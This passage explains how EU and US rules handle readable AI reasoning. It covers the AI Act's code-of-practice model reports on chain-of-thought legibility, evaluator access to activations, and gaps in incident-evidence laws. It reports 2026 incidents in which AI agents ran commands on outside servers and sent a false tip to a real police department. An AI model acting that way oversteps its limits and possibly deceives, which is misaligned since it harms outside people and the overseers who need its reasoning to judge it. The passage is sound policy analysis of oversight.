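The closest thing to a legal requirement for a text step is in the European Union. Article 55(1) of the AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are binding, but they don't mention readable reasoning. A voluntary code of practice contains the details. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators presume a company following the code complies with the Act, while other companies have to prove compliance in another way.

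The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of this code requires a company that signs to send the EU's AI Office a model report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report describes the architecture in general terms and explains how it differs from the company's other models. It also has to include information the office needs to judge whether the model changes the overall risk, for example that its chain of thought is "less legible by humans" or that a new architecture makes models much more efficient or capable. A company can get up to 15 extra business days for the full report, but only if it sends an interim version that contains this information. It generally has to update the reports on its most capable models every six months.

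Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the 2025 position paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, which Pachocki co-wrote, asked developers to report monitorability. Under the code, that report goes to a regulator, and the company doesn't have to publish it.

The code also provides for outside evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), they should have adequate access, which can include activations as well as chains of thought. For a latent reasoner, the activations would be more useful. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning among the measures a company may take to reduce a risk. A company can choose other measures, so the code doesn't require anyone to keep a text step.

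The model report also comes too late for some important systems, because it is due when a model goes on sale. The main model in the Hugging Face breach, for example, was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Redwood's proposal would have covered that model if it was capable enough.

O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds*, in the legal publication Lawfare, that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that progress in capabilities must not reduce the ability to scrutinise a model. They begin with the incidents of 2026, including the Hugging Face breach and the Anthropic agents that ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. In such a case, the police would want to know whether the agent meant to deceive them, misunderstood its task or took the exercise for a simulation. The tip would look the same in all three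 cases, so they would need a record of the agent's reasoning to find out.

American state laws require developers to report safety incidents, but LaRoche (2026) notes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that they don't specify what evidence a developer must keep. A company could therefore report an incident on time and have no readable record to show an investigator.
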